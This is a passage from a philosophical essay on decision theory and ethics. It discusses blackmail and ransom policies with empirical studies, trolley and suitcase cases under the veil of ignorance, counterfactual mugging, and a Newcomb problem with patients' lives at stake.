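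A policy of refusing also doesn't help against a blackmailer who has committed herself first. Suppose she writes to everyone whose secrets she knows, without considering who will pay, and has set up a computer that publishes each secret unless the money arrives. Refusers get as many letters as payers, so they lose $1,000,000 where payers lose only the amount demanded. Policy-level reasoning now recommends paying. But this gives blackmailers a reason to ignore their own predictions, and if potential victims foresee that, they have a reason to commit to refusing before any letter arrives. If both sides commit, the secrets come out and everybody loses. FDT as originally presented doesn't settle whose commitment should count as fixed. Gauthier suspected that threats might be pointless among fully rational people, but left the question open.

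Schwarz makes a related point about the claim that followers of FDT do better. An engineer would be unwise to build an agent that follows FDT in a world where somebody punished such agents by giving them worse options. His remedy for promises, which keeps CDT but changes what the agent cares about, would also work against ordinary blackmailers. An agent proud enough to prefer ruining its blackmailer to paying would refuse, and blackmailers who recognised its pride would leave it alone. This kind of pride does not suit an impartial consequentialist, because in her view hush money mostly moves wealth from one person to another, while exposure harms them both.

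### Ransoms and the next hostage

Governments have to choose a policy of this kind whenever terrorists take their citizens hostage. If they refuse to pay, the present hostage may die. The justification for refusing is that kidnappers will take fewer people later.

The American policy began almost by accident, when President Nixon's answer about one incident became the general rule. In 1973 the terrorist group Black September was holding diplomats in Khartoum, Sudan, and Nixon told a reporter that the United States would not give in to blackmail. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) recounts that the kidnappers heard his answer on the news and murdered two Americans and a Belgian a few hours later.

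The case for this rule is mostly causal. A ransom funds further kidnappings and shows other groups that kidnapping is profitable, so a follower of CDT would count both effects against paying. Policy-level reasoning adds something only when a government could pay in secret and without funding further kidnappings. The government would then have a reason to refuse only if kidnappers choose their victims by correctly predicting which governments would pay in secret.

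Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tried to measure how concessions affect later kidnappings. They compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they gave in to terrorists, using a statistical model to find when the underlying rate of kidnapping shifted. Successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more between 1978 and 2013. Todd Sandler told Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, that each hostage freed by a concession leads to roughly one more being taken.

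Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had reached a different conclusion decades earlier, after the State Department asked for their help in 1972. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins 2018) reports that they studied hostage incidents in nine countries and found little correlation between how governments negotiated and whether further kidnappings followed. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a report from the Washington think tank New America, likewise found no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken. The United States and Britain officially refuse to make concessions, yet the report counted 225 American hostages since 2001, more than from any other country, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British.

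These findings conflict less than they seem to. New America compared totals for different nationalities, which also depend on how many people from each country work in dangerous places and how much attention their capture attracts. Sandler accepts that terrorists would target Americans more than anyone else whatever the US government did, but thinks they would have taken even more Americans hostage if it had paid ransoms. Comparing totals can't show whether he is right. The RAND researchers studied a period when terrorists most often demanded the release of prisoners, so their results may not apply to groups that kidnap for money.

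The estimates by Brandt and colleagues have a different weakness, which is that governments don't make concessions at random. If a region becomes more dangerous, more of a country's citizens may be kidnapped there and its government may make more deals, even if the deals don't cause the kidnappings. Governments also hide many of their payments, which makes it hard to know which countries concede. The study is good evidence that ransoms encourage kidnapping, but the exact percentages are less certain.

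Jenkins gives reasons why a policy of refusing might not deter kidnappers. They may not know about it, or may not believe it, since American families and companies have often paid ransoms and the government itself secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages out of Lebanon. Other kidnappers know the policy and don't care, because they want publicity, a shield against attack or a concession from some other government. Some make demands they expect the government to reject, so that they can murder the hostages and blame its stubbornness. Refusing can't deter kidnappers who were never counting on payment, just as it can't deter a blackmailer who writes to everyone.

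Hostages whose governments refuse also fare much worse. According to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, jihadist groups freed eight in ten of their hostages from the European Union, but only one in three Britons and one in four Americans. These rates can be combined with the highest estimate of how far concessions encourage kidnapping:

| | Kidnappings | Share freed | Hostages not freed |
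|---|---|---|---|
| Government refuses | 100 | 25% | 75 |
| Government concedes | 187 | 80% | 37 |
| Government concedes, but kidnappers free fewer | 187 | 50% | 94 |

If concessions raised the share of Americans freed to the European level, about half as many hostages would remain unfreed, even with 87 percent more kidnappings. With that increase, concessions leave fewer people unfreed only if they raise the share freed from 25 percent to more than about 60 percent. But some groups take Americans to kill them on camera, and no payment would save those hostages. The table leaves out the suffering of the additional people who are captured and later released, and the victims of attacks that ransoms help pay for. New America estimated that ransoms provided at most 4 percent of the income of the Islamic State, or ISIS, in 2014, but a group with fewer other sources of money could depend on them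 far more.

An official deciding about a single hostage weighs different figures from someone choosing a policy for all hostages. If paying would raise this hostage's chance of release from 25 to 80 percent, the expected gain is 0.55 of a release. If the payment leads to one more kidnapping, as Sandler suggests, and the government pays again, the next hostage has a 20 percent chance of not being freed. But that second payment may lead to a third kidnapping, and so on without end. An official who counts only the next hostage will pay every time, although after three payments the expected number of further hostages not freed is 0.6, which outweighs the original gain. She can avoid this mistake without FDT by counting all the later kidnappings that her payment would cause.

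Jenkins concludes that what happens to the kidnappers appears to matter most. Kidnappings decline where the authorities catch the kidnappers, punish them severely and break up their groups. Unlike a refusal to pay, these measures can deter kidnappers who can't predict how a government will negotiate, and they don't require giving up a hostage who could have been saved.

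## Pushing one person off a bridge, judged before anyone knows their place

A government that refuses to pay a ransom risks a known hostage's life to protect people who can't yet be identified. In the footbridge case, everyone who could gain or lose is already there. A trolley is heading toward five workers, and a bystander could save them by pushing a large stranger off the bridge. Most people think the bystander shouldn't do this. An international network of researchers put dilemmas of this kind to more than 27,000 people in 45 countries. According to Eötvös Loránd University's *Would you sacrifice a human to save five others*, people found it much less acceptable to sacrifice one person for several if they had to use their own physical strength.

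Now suppose that each of the six people is inside a closed suitcase. Five suitcases are on the track and one is on the bridge, and neither the six people nor the bystander knows who is in which. If the bystander does nothing, each person has a 5/6 chance of dying. If she pushes the suitcase off the bridge, each has a 1/6 chance, so all six have the same selfish reason to want her to push.

Reasoning about policies gave the surgeon, the hitchhiker and the voter reasons to behave better than an act-by-act calculation required, but on the bridge it favours killing someone who has threatened nobody. An act consequentialist who uses CDT doesn't need this argument, because she would push one person to save five anyway. The argument matters more to people who reject consequentialism, and to the man who would be pushed.

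### What is better for each of the six

In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) argues that you should do what is best in expectation for everybody. He argues partly against deontologists, who hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they have better results. He starts from dealings with one person, where it is fine to act in that person's expected interests. Many such dealings can add up to a dealing with a group, so it should also be fine to act in the expected interests of everyone in the group.

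Six numbered tickets can illustrate the step from one person to six. Each person draws a ticket without looking at it. Under rule A, a person dies unless he holds number 6. Under rule B, he dies only if he holds number 6. Everyone starts under rule A, so five people will die. Moving one person to rule B cuts his chance of death from 5/6 to 1/6 and affects nobody else, so moving him seems kind. Moving each of the others is just as kind. Once you have moved all six, only the holder of number 6 dies, which is the same outcome as if you had pushed the suitcase.

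On the bridge, the five live because another person's body stops the trolley, whereas nobody in the ticket example survives because somebody else dies. A deontologist who objects to using people as a means can therefore approve of all six moves and still reject the push. But it is hard to see why the people in the suitcases should want her to reject it, since their chances of survival are the same in both cases.

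Hare defends the general principle, which he calls Prospectism, in *The Limits of Kindness*. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book gives a gentler example. You can row left and save a stranded person in three hours, or row right and save a different person in two and a half. If each person is equally likely to be on either side, rowing right is better for both in prospect, because each has the same chance of rescue either way and any rescue would come sooner. Few people would object to rowing right, but unlike pushing someone off a bridge, it doesn't involve killing anyone.

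Some deontologists would allow the push while nobody knows who is where and forbid it once people know. This view is hard to apply when people are about to find out. A bystander who starts to push and then learns who is in the suitcase would have to stop halfway. She could avoid this by looking ahead and never starting anything she expects to abandon. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* offers a case meant to defeat that reply. At noon, three people are in suitcases. All of them will have looked out by one o'clock, and the trolley will not pass under the bridge until a quarter past one.

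At noon, sacrificing whoever is on the bridge would cut each person's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3. By one o'clock, it would mean killing somebody who knows he would otherwise live. A deontologist can accept that the killing is permitted at noon and forbidden an hour later, though this seems odd when the same person dies in both cases. Someone who knows his place can refuse, and what we may do to people often depends on whether they refuse.

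### An observer who could be anyone

The economist John Harsanyi, who also devised the case of the thousand voters, based a whole theory of morality on this kind of ignorance. Kariv and Zame (2009) describe the model he published in 1953 and 1955. Someone who compares two social systems should choose as if he had the same probability of occupying each position in them. If there are n people and uᵢ is how well life goes for person i, the value of a system is:

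Value = (1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

For a fixed number of people, the system with the highest average utility also has the highest total, so Harsanyi's impartial observer is a utilitarian. If we count survival as 1 and death as 0, pushing has an expected value of 5/6 for him, and doing nothing has an expected value of 1/6.

John Rawls used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, but reached a different conclusion. He thought people who didn't know their own position should choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule economists call maximin. Kariv and Zame trace the disagreement to how the two men treated uncertainty. Maximin doesn't settle the bridge case, because somebody dies whatever the bystander does and the worst position is equally bad either way. Rawls also meant the veil for choosing the basic principles of a society, not for deciding single emergencies.

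How much risk a person should accept behind the veil is debatable. Buchak (2017) compares a policy that gives different people different kinds of lives to one person's gamble on a company, which has a 20 percent chance of failing and leaving its founder in an unpleasant job. A cautious person might turn down the gamble even if its average result were good, and so might also reject a policy that makes most people richer and a few miserable. In the bridge case, caution doesn't affect the choice, because both options risk the same loss and even the most cautious person would prefer a 1/6 chance of it to a 5/6 chance.

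### Does the veil change people's minds?

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested this in seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 participants. (This Greene is the psychologist Joshua Greene, not the philosopher who wrote with Levinstein.) In the footbridge experiment, one group first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people and said what they would selfishly want the bystander to do. They then judged the ordinary version, in which everyone's place is known. They were more likely to approve of the push than a control group that judged only the ordinary version.

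The exercise had a similar effect on people's choices in dilemmas about medicine, self-driving cars and charity. Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) describes the charity experiment, in which Americans could give $200 to cure two people of blindness in India or one in the United States. Participants were more likely to choose India if they had first imagined having a two in three chance of being one of the two people in India and a one in three chance of being the American.

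Huang and colleagues tested whether any exercise with probabilities would have made people more calculating. They gave 735 people a case about a self-driving car that could kill either its one passenger or nine pedestrians. Some imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, the fair odds for ten people, and others a 9 in 10 chance. Both groups had to think about numbers and imagine themselves in other people's places, but those given the fair odds were more likely to approve afterwards of a car that saved the nine.

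The same method worked on a dilemma that hospitals feared they would face in 2020. A 65-year-old arrives just before a 25-year-old, only one ventilator is left, and whoever gets it will live to 80. Behind the veil, a participant is equally likely to be either patient, so giving the ventilator to the older one offers a 50 percent chance of 15 more years, and giving it to the younger one offers a 50 percent chance of 55. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues tested this with 414 people and then with 1,276 in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*. In both studies, the exercise moved people towards saving the younger patient. Older participants opposed this without the exercise and favoured it after it.

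Bruno and colleagues report that Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, objected to the odds in the car experiment because a participant with a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian will choose to save the pedestrians out of selfishness. That is true, but Harsanyi's argument relies on a selfish observer, whose equal chance of being each person is supposed to make his selfishness fair. If participants instead had a 50 percent chance of being the passenger, the passenger would count nine times as much as each pedestrian.

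Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, gave 239 Italians a third option. A self-driving car with one passenger is about to hit three pedestrians, and participants chose among three sets of survival chances:

| Option | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 2.00 |
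| Save the most people | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 2.98 |
| Improve the worst chance | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 2.08 |

Participants first saw the percentages without knowing which belonged to whom. They then learned which percentages went with which role, but not which role was theirs. Finally, half learned that they were the passenger and half that they were a pedestrian who would probably die if the car protected the passenger.

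| What participants knew | Protect the passenger | Save the most people | Improve the worst chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages only | 3.8% | 63.6% | 32.6% |
| Roles, but not their own | 6.2% | 51.9% | 41.8% |
| That they were the passenger | 28.3% | 27.5% | 44.2% |
| That they were a pedestrian | 5.0% | 72.3% | 22.7% |

The drop from 51.9 to 27.5 percent is consistent with people judging a sacrifice differently once they know it is theirs. But behind the veil, a third or more of the participants gave up almost a whole expected life to improve the worst chance, which Harsanyi's observer would never do. Everyone also answered the questions in the same order, so some may have tried to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

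Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings give further support to consequentialism. The findings do count against the suspicion that people reject the greater good only because they have thought too little. Some people change their minds after thinking about it from everyone's side. But the exercise covers only chances of survival, and leaves out everything else a person might care about, such as who kills whom. A deontologist can say that it leads people to overlook the man's right not to be killed, and the experiments can't show whether overlooking it is a mistake.

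### A coin that has already landed

The counterfactual mugging puzzle isolates the question that the man on the bridge faces, with money at stake instead of a life. A rich and honest stranger has tossed a fair coin, and it has landed tails. He asks you for $100 and explains that if it had landed heads, he would have given you $10,000, but only if he had predicted that you would pay on tails. His predictions are always right, and you will never meet him again.

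Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth:

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

A policy of refusing is worth nothing, so anyone who could choose a policy in advance would choose to pay. After the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing, so followers of both CDT and EDT refuse. Paying is the better policy even if the stranger predicts imperfectly, as long as he is more than 1 percentage point more likely to reward a payer than a refuser.

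In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett credits the puzzle to Vladimir Nesov, who described it in 2009. It is harder than the hitchhiker's problem because the hitchhiker is alive only as a result of being someone who pays, while you have gained nothing from being such a person and know that you never will. Gauthier would have people keep a commitment only if they end up better off than if they had never made it, which is true of the hitchhiker but not of you.

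The large man also fails it:

| | Before anyone knows | Afterwards, for the person who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | Paying gains $4,950 on average | Paying loses $100 |
| Footbridge | A push cuts each person's chance of death from 5/6 to 1/6 | A push raises his chance of death from zero to certainty |

The cases differ in who benefits. Once the coin has landed tails, your $100 helps only a rich stranger, whereas the man's death saves five people who are really on the track. An impartial consequentialist can therefore justify pushing him without appealing to what he would have wanted earlier. But if the veil is supposed to give the man himself a reason to accept the push, it has to be the same reason that would persuade you to hand over the $100. He would have to care about a situation in which he was on the track, even though he can see that he is on the bridge.

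Barnett thinks you should pay. Barnett's policy-based causal decision theory treats an agent's policy as a physical fact that causes both her acts and other people's predictions of them. When the agent evaluates a policy, she ignores whatever she has learned since it formed, including how the coin landed. Barnett admits to having no compelling argument for ignoring that information in the coin case alone, but points out that the hitchhiker needs the same ability to ignore what she knows to make a credible promise. The defence is weakest where the two cases differ: the hitchhiker got a ride to the city in return.

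A con man could toss a coin until it lands tails and only then make the offer, exploiting anyone whose policy is to pay. Barnett answers that this would be a different problem, in which the policy of paying always loses, so under the theory you should refuse. Barnett is right, but you may not know whether the stranger is honest. If s is the share of such strangers who are honest, paying is the better policy when s × $4,950 is more than (1 − s) × $100, which means when more than about 2 percent are honest. Most people would put the real share far lower, which may partly explain why paying seems foolish.

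### How much should one forget?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, is sympathetic to acting on the policy one would have wanted to commit to. He considers the main objection, which rests on what the philosopher William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that when you are certain what each option will bring you, you should choose the one that brings you most. Paying the stranger violates this principle, and so does paying the driver in the city. Carlsmith finds it attractive but not decisive. He would gladly pay the driver, and he suspects that much of the dispute over whether to call paying "rational" is about words, since everyone agrees that it is good to be a person who pays.

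Carlsmith is more troubled by the choice of a starting point. A policy is best relative to some state of knowledge, and the idea of a policy doesn't determine which one. You could go back to just before the coin toss, to your childhood, or to a time before you existed. He notes that people's younger selves were often ignorant and held beliefs they have since rejected, so it isn't obvious why anyone should defer to them. From far enough back, the hitchhiker might even prefer a policy of refusing the ride, to discourage her younger self from taking foolish trips into the desert.

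Often the agent never had exactly the knowledge that would make the policy look favourable. In Carlsmith's version of the mugging, the stranger uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, he asks for $1,000, and if it is even, he gives $1,000,000 to people who would have paid had it been odd. Someone who thinks odd and even equally likely values the policy of paying at $499,500. But the digit was always odd, and you may have known this before you heard of the stranger. In that case, you can only get the $499,500 figure by imagining someone who knows about the offer but doesn't know the digit.

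Barnett's theory sets a definite starting point, the earliest physical system that faithfully carries out the agent's way of deciding. For a computer program this is its original code, and for a person it is some collection of neurons. The coin landed after that, so under this theory you should ignore the result. A digit of pi didn't become odd at any particular time, so it is unclear whether you should also ignore the fact that it is odd. It is also hard to say when a person's way of deciding took shape.

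In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Nesov warned that an agent who sets aside a great deal of knowledge may no longer be able to work out the best policy, because she has to consider a huge range of situations she might have been in. Her policy would cover more cases, but she would have less control over what happens in any of them.

The starting point matters as much on the bridge. Suppose a town has 5,000 track workers and 1,000 large people who never go near the track, and that one runaway trolley a year threatens five workers. A policy of pushing a large person each time has these effects on the yearly risk of death:

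| What a person knows about herself | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 in 6,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| She is a track worker | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| She is large | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |

The policy is better for everybody only if they don't know their own size and job. Adults have always known these things, so large people can reasonably ask why anyone should judge the policy from a position no adult has ever been in. A utilitarian can answer that this position gives nobody an unfair advantage. But that answer appeals to impartiality, and someone who already accepts that everyone's life counts equally doesn't need the veil of ignorance to see that five deaths are worse than one.

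### Nobody agreed to the gamble

Hare's argument and Harsanyi's both rely on what people would want. If six workers took turns on the bridge and had actually agreed that whoever was there should be pushed, each would have accepted the risk of being pushed in return for protection while on the track. Pushing the one on the bridge would then resemble holding him to a promise, though many people would think he could still change his mind. In the ordinary footbridge case, nobody has agreed to anything, and the bystander accepts the risk on the man's behalf when she already knows that he is the one who would be pushed.

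It doesn't follow from the fact that an agreement would have been wise that people should act as if they had made it. Barnett gives a simple example, which grew out of a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you, but people who registered last year get $100 off. Registering was clearly the right thing to do, since you would have gained $50 overall. You can't remember whether you did. If p is the probability that you did, joining now is worth:

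p × $50 − (1 − p) × $50 = $100 × p − $50

You should join only if you think there is at least a 50% chance that you registered. Barnett uses the case to defend policy-based reasoning, arguing that a careful version of it gives the same answer as CDT. The bridge case differs because the man knows that he never registered, so his p is zero.

Carlsmith's puzzles also concern one person who decides for herself. If you ignore how the coin landed and pay, you lose your own $100 for a policy you endorse. The bystander would be deciding on the man's behalf to ignore what the man knows, and the man would die. Even if a decision theory can establish which of her own past viewpoints an agent should honour, it can't by itself give her the authority to hold somebody else to one of his.

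Philosophers often put this objection in terms of the separateness of persons. Someone can reasonably accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person gets the pain and the benefit. When one person is harmed and five others benefit, nobody's own benefit makes up for the harm they suffer, as the patient's does. Behind the veil, the six lives look like six possible futures of a single chooser, but a critic will say that they belong to six different people.

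In *The ethics of morphing*, Hare (2009) defends trading one person's losses against another's gains. He imagines a long series of possible situations in which one person changes, by tiny steps, into a different person. At the start of the series, the costs and benefits fall within one life, and trading them off is fine. At the end, they fall in two lives. If no tiny step could make the trade-off wrong, it should still be fine at the end.

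The weak point in Hare's argument is its assumption about tiny steps. The man who earns $10,000 each time he turns up an electric current can't feel any single increase, yet he ends up in agony. Small differences in who somebody is might add up in the same way, so that the reasons for a trade-off fade along the series without disappearing at any one step. The argument does challenge anyone who thinks there is a sharp line between one life and two, but it is less of a challenge to somebody who thinks the line is blurred and the bystander and the large man are clearly on opposite sides of it.

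### Why the surgeon and the bystander can get different answers

The transplant case has the same numbers as the bridge. If the young man and the five patients didn't know which of them was healthy, each would have a 5/6 chance of dying if the surgeon did nothing and a 1/6 chance if she killed the healthy one. With only the six people involved behind the veil, they would favour the killing in both cases. The policy-level argument against the surgeon came from including everyone else who might need a hospital.

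In the city of 200,000 patients, the surgeon's policy led to more deaths than it prevented once enough people avoided care. Someone who could be any of the 200,000 would then reject it, though someone who could be any of the six would welcome it. People who heard that bystanders push strangers off bridges might avoid footbridges, but unlike avoiding doctors, this wouldn't be dangerous. They would lose only a few minutes by walking to a level crossing.

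If the killing on the bridge is wrong for the same reason as the killing in the hospital, as Thomson thought, this difference is irrelevant. Policy-level reasoning can condemn the surgeon and approve of the bystander, but it does so by counting the behaviour of people who are not on the operating table or the track, without identifying any difference between the two victims' objections to being killed.

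The result also depends on which features of a case the policy may mention, as in the collapse objection to rule consequentialism. "Push whoever is on the bridge" gets unanimous support because it gives all six people a better chance of surviving before they know their places. "Push this man" has the bystander perform the same physical act, but it doesn't get unanimous support because it gives only five of them a better chance and kills the sixth.

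A realistic policy would also have to cover bystanders who are mistaken. Let w be the probability that a push saves five people who would otherwise have died, and suppose the person pushed always dies. Each push then saves 5 × w lives on average and kills one person, so the policy reduces deaths only if w is above 1/5. In the thought experiment, w is 1. For real bystanders following the rule "push someone whenever you believe it will save five", w would be far below 1/5, because a human body would hardly ever stop a trolley. Six people who didn't know their places would have good reason to vote against that rule, even though each would still want to be saved by the rare bystander who was right.

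## A Newcomb problem played for human lives

The bystander on the bridge can at least say that five people will live because she pushed one. In a version of Newcomb's problem played for lives, a doctor may let a patient die without causing anyone else to live. Suppose that 1,001 patients have a fatal disease and each needs a dose made for them alone. The open box holds the dose for a patient called Omar. A predictor with 99 percent accuracy has put the other 1,000 doses in the opaque box if it foresaw that the doctor would take only that box, and has left it empty if it foresaw that she would take both. She can't come back for anything she leaves behind, and she cares about all the patients equally. On average, each choice goes with this many survivors:

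One box: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 lives

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1 = 11 lives

Yet whatever the opaque box holds, the doctor saves one more person by taking both, and that person is Omar.

Giving the patient a name shows who gains and who loses. Before the predictor makes its forecast, the patients' chances of survival are:

| | Omar | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor is a one-boxer | 0% | 99% |
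| The doctor is a two-boxer | 100% | 1% |

If nobody knew whose dose would go in the open box, each patient would have a 98.9 percent chance of surviving with a one-boxing doctor and a 1.1 percent chance with a two-boxing one, so they would all ask for the one-boxer. But once the predictor has acted, none of them has a reason to want the doctor to leave Omar's dose behind. If the other doses are in the opaque box, she will hand them out anyway, and if they aren't, letting Omar die won't put them there.

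A difference of 979 lives suggests that something has gone wrong. The flaw could lie in consequentialism or in CDT. As in the famine-relief case, it can't lie in the consequentialist's account of the good, because one-boxers and two-boxers rank the results in the same order. There may also be no flaw, if the predictor leaves some doctors with fewer people to save.

### The act she knows to be best

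Schwarz's *One-boxing and objective consequentialism* considers a form of consequentialism that ignores probabilities. Objective consequentialists think people ought to do whatever would have the best results given all the facts, including those nobody knows. One of these facts is what the opaque box contains. Taking both boxes saves one more person whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the doctor objectively ought to take both. She knows this even though she doesn't know what the opaque box contains.

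According to EDT, she would still be irrational to take both. Schwarz admits this isn't a logical contradiction, but thinks a decision theory shouldn't imply that a morally perfect agent is irrational for doing what she knows she morally ought to do. The objection applies to every theory that recommends taking one box, including the timeless decision theory that orthonormal's surgeon follows. Schwarz adds that it isn't only a problem for consequentialists, since almost any sensible moral theory can be expressed as a ranking of outcomes.

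One-boxers can reply that a person should sometimes choose an act she knows isn't objectively the best. Spencer and Wells give an example with money in *Why Take Both Boxes?* that works equally well with medicine. In the medical version, the doctor may take one of three boxes. The middle box holds nine doses. One outer box holds ten and the other is empty, but she can't tell which is which. She should take the middle box, because an outer box holds only five doses on average, even though she knows that one of the outer boxes would be better.

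Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers, use the example to explain why Newcomb's problem is different. With three boxes, the doctor doesn't know which act is objectively best, so the objective "ought" can't guide her. In Newcomb's problem she does know. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If an agent can know that one option has the best actual result, and would still know it after deciding on that option, rationality requires her to choose it.
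2. In Newcomb's problem, she can know this about taking both boxes, and would still know it after deciding to take both.
3. Rationality therefore requires her to take both.

The first premise includes the words "would still know it" because a predictor can set things up so that acting on knowledge destroys it. Suppose there are four boxes in a row. The two in the middle hold nine doses each. The predictor has put ten doses in the end box on the opposite side from the box it expects the doctor to take, and left the other end box empty. If she expects to take the middle-left box, she can infer that the ten doses are on the far right. But if she decided to take them, she would have to conclude that the predictor had foreseen this and put them on the far left. Spencer and Wells think she should settle for nine doses.

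They also reject CDT as a general rule. In one counterexample, the doctor may take either an envelope with 40 doses or one of two closed boxes, A and B, which hold 100 doses between them. The predictor puts all 100 doses in B if it expects her to take A, all 100 in A if it expects her to take B, and 50 in each if it expects her to take the envelope. Under CDT, the values of the two boxes always add up to 100, so at least one is worth 50 or more, and the theory never recommends the envelope. But a doctor who takes either box will almost certainly find it empty. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, she saves at most one person on average, when she could have saved 40 by taking the envelope.

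This is a flaw in CDT, and a consequentialist has good reason to correct it. Spencer and Wells would follow CDT only when the agent can decide on the option CDT ranks highest and still believe that it ranks highest. Their correction rules out CDT's advice about the envelope but not about Omar, because a doctor who has decided to take both boxes still knows that taking both is better.

To resist the argument, one-boxers must deny that people objectively ought to do whatever has the best actual result. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends one-boxing, suggested an alternative to Spencer and Wells. On this view, an agent objectively ought to do what she would expect to turn out best if she knew every fact whose probability doesn't vary with her choice. Those facts don't include the contents of the opaque box, so the doctor ought to take one box.

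Spencer and Wells test Ahmed's proposal on the case with the envelope. If box A in fact holds all 100 doses, it seems clear that the doctor objectively ought to take A, but on Ahmed's view she ought to take the envelope. Followers of FDT must accept the harder conclusion that the doctor should let Omar die while she can see the other 1,000 doses in front of her, since their theory recommends leaving the smaller prize even when both boxes are transparent.

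The argument makes one-boxing seem harder to accept but doesn't refute it. Spencer and Wells find it obvious that the agent objectively ought to take both boxes, but a committed one-boxer may not.

### Why one-boxing doctors save more people

One-boxers usually appeal to results. If two-boxing doctors are so wise, why do so few of their patients survive? Spencer and Wells answer that the two groups don't start with equal opportunities. Imagine 1,000 doctors of each kind, each with her own boxes and her own 1,001 patients:

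| | Doctors with a full opaque box | Lives each of them saves | Doctors with an empty opaque box | Lives each of them saves | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 990 |
| Two-boxers | 10 | 1,001 | 990 | 1 | 11 |

Among people with a full box, two-boxers do better than one-boxers, and the same is true among people with an empty box. Two-boxers do worse overall only because so few of them have a full box. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A hospital that attracts the sickest patients can have a higher death rate than a worse hospital, even if it gives every kind of patient a better chance. The better hospital shouldn't copy the worse one's methods. The two-boxing doctor's case is different because her way of making decisions is the reason her patients' doses are missing, whereas the hospital's patients would have been just as sick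 anywhere else.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who helped to develop CDT in the 1970s, replied that the predictor rewards irrationality, so it is no surprise that irrational people do well. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018), who also wrote about Molly's vote with Levinstein, accepts this only as a claim that the predictor rewards one-boxing, which Gibbard and Harper consider irrational. The predictor fills the box for anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Rewarding people for being irrational, or for following EDT, would be a different problem, and Greene would not use it to compare theories, just as nobody would judge a flu treatment by a trial in which someone poisoned all the patients who received it. Greene thinks two-boxers should admit that rational agents end up worse off in Newcomb's problem.

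Greene proposes to test decision theories the way scientists test medicines, by changing one thing and observing what follows. If we change only the doctor's act and hold the prediction fixed, taking both boxes saves one more person. If we instead change the theory she uses and let the predictor respond, a theory that recommends one box saves 979 more people than one that recommends two. Both differences are ordinary causal effects. In Greene's view, one-boxers can therefore accept that only causation matters, as long as they use it to judge decision theories instead of acts.

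This gives one-boxers a better argument than the success of EDT alone. Followers of EDT do well with an opaque box, but if both boxes are transparent they take both, and do as badly as followers of CDT. Greene wants a theory that does well in both versions. In the disease case, it should also ignore the gene, which the son's choice of theory can't affect.

None of the theories Greene examines fully succeeds. McClennen's resolute chooser keeps to plans she has already made, but a doctor who first hears of the predictor when she sees the boxes has made no plan, so she takes both boxes. The philosopher Christopher Meacham says she should follow the strategy she would have chosen before she had any evidence. From that standpoint, she can't tell whether the prediction has been made yet. If she thinks there is less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is still to come, Meacham's theory may also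 recommend taking both. Greene suggests FDT might avoid this problem, because its recommendations don't depend on when the prediction happens.

Greene's approach also doesn't support one-boxing if the predictor made its forecast before the doctor was born. The doctor's decision theory can't have caused that forecast, so the experiment would test whatever produced her instead of how well she decides. This limit is surprising because she would face the same boxes and the same 1,001 patients.

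The experiments also can't establish whether we should be changing the decision theory or the act. A hospital deciding what kind of doctor to train should compare decision theories, but a doctor who already has the boxes in front of her is choosing an act, so the natural experiment for her is one that changes her act.

In *Two-boxing is irrational*, Noonan asks what a two-boxer is trying to achieve. A one-boxer in the original problem can say she wants a million dollars. A two-boxer can't say she is doing what will get her the most money, because she expects to get $1,000 and believes she will get a million if she takes one box. She can say only that she wants more than she *would* get by taking one box.

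Noonan thinks an aim like this can justify an act only if it leads to another aim that doesn't involve what would have happened. Suppose a businesswoman wants to make more from a deal than her rival would have made. If she thinks he would have made $1 million, she can aim to make more than $1 million, which rules out an easy deal worth $900,000. The two-boxer's aim doesn't help her like this. Once she has decided to take both boxes, she thinks the opaque one is empty, so her corresponding aim would be to get more than nothing. But she must admit that she will also get more than nothing if she takes one box.

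The doctor has a plain aim that only taking both boxes will achieve, which is that Omar lives. This doesn't fully answer Noonan, because the doctor cares about all the patients equally and needs a reason to focus on Omar when taking one box would be a sign that 1,000 people will live. Her reason is that the others would be no better off if she let him die. This is another claim about what would happen, but it seems a perfectly good reason to save somebody. The doctor can therefore reject Noonan's restriction on aims more easily than someone who only wants money.

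### When the doctor might be the prediction

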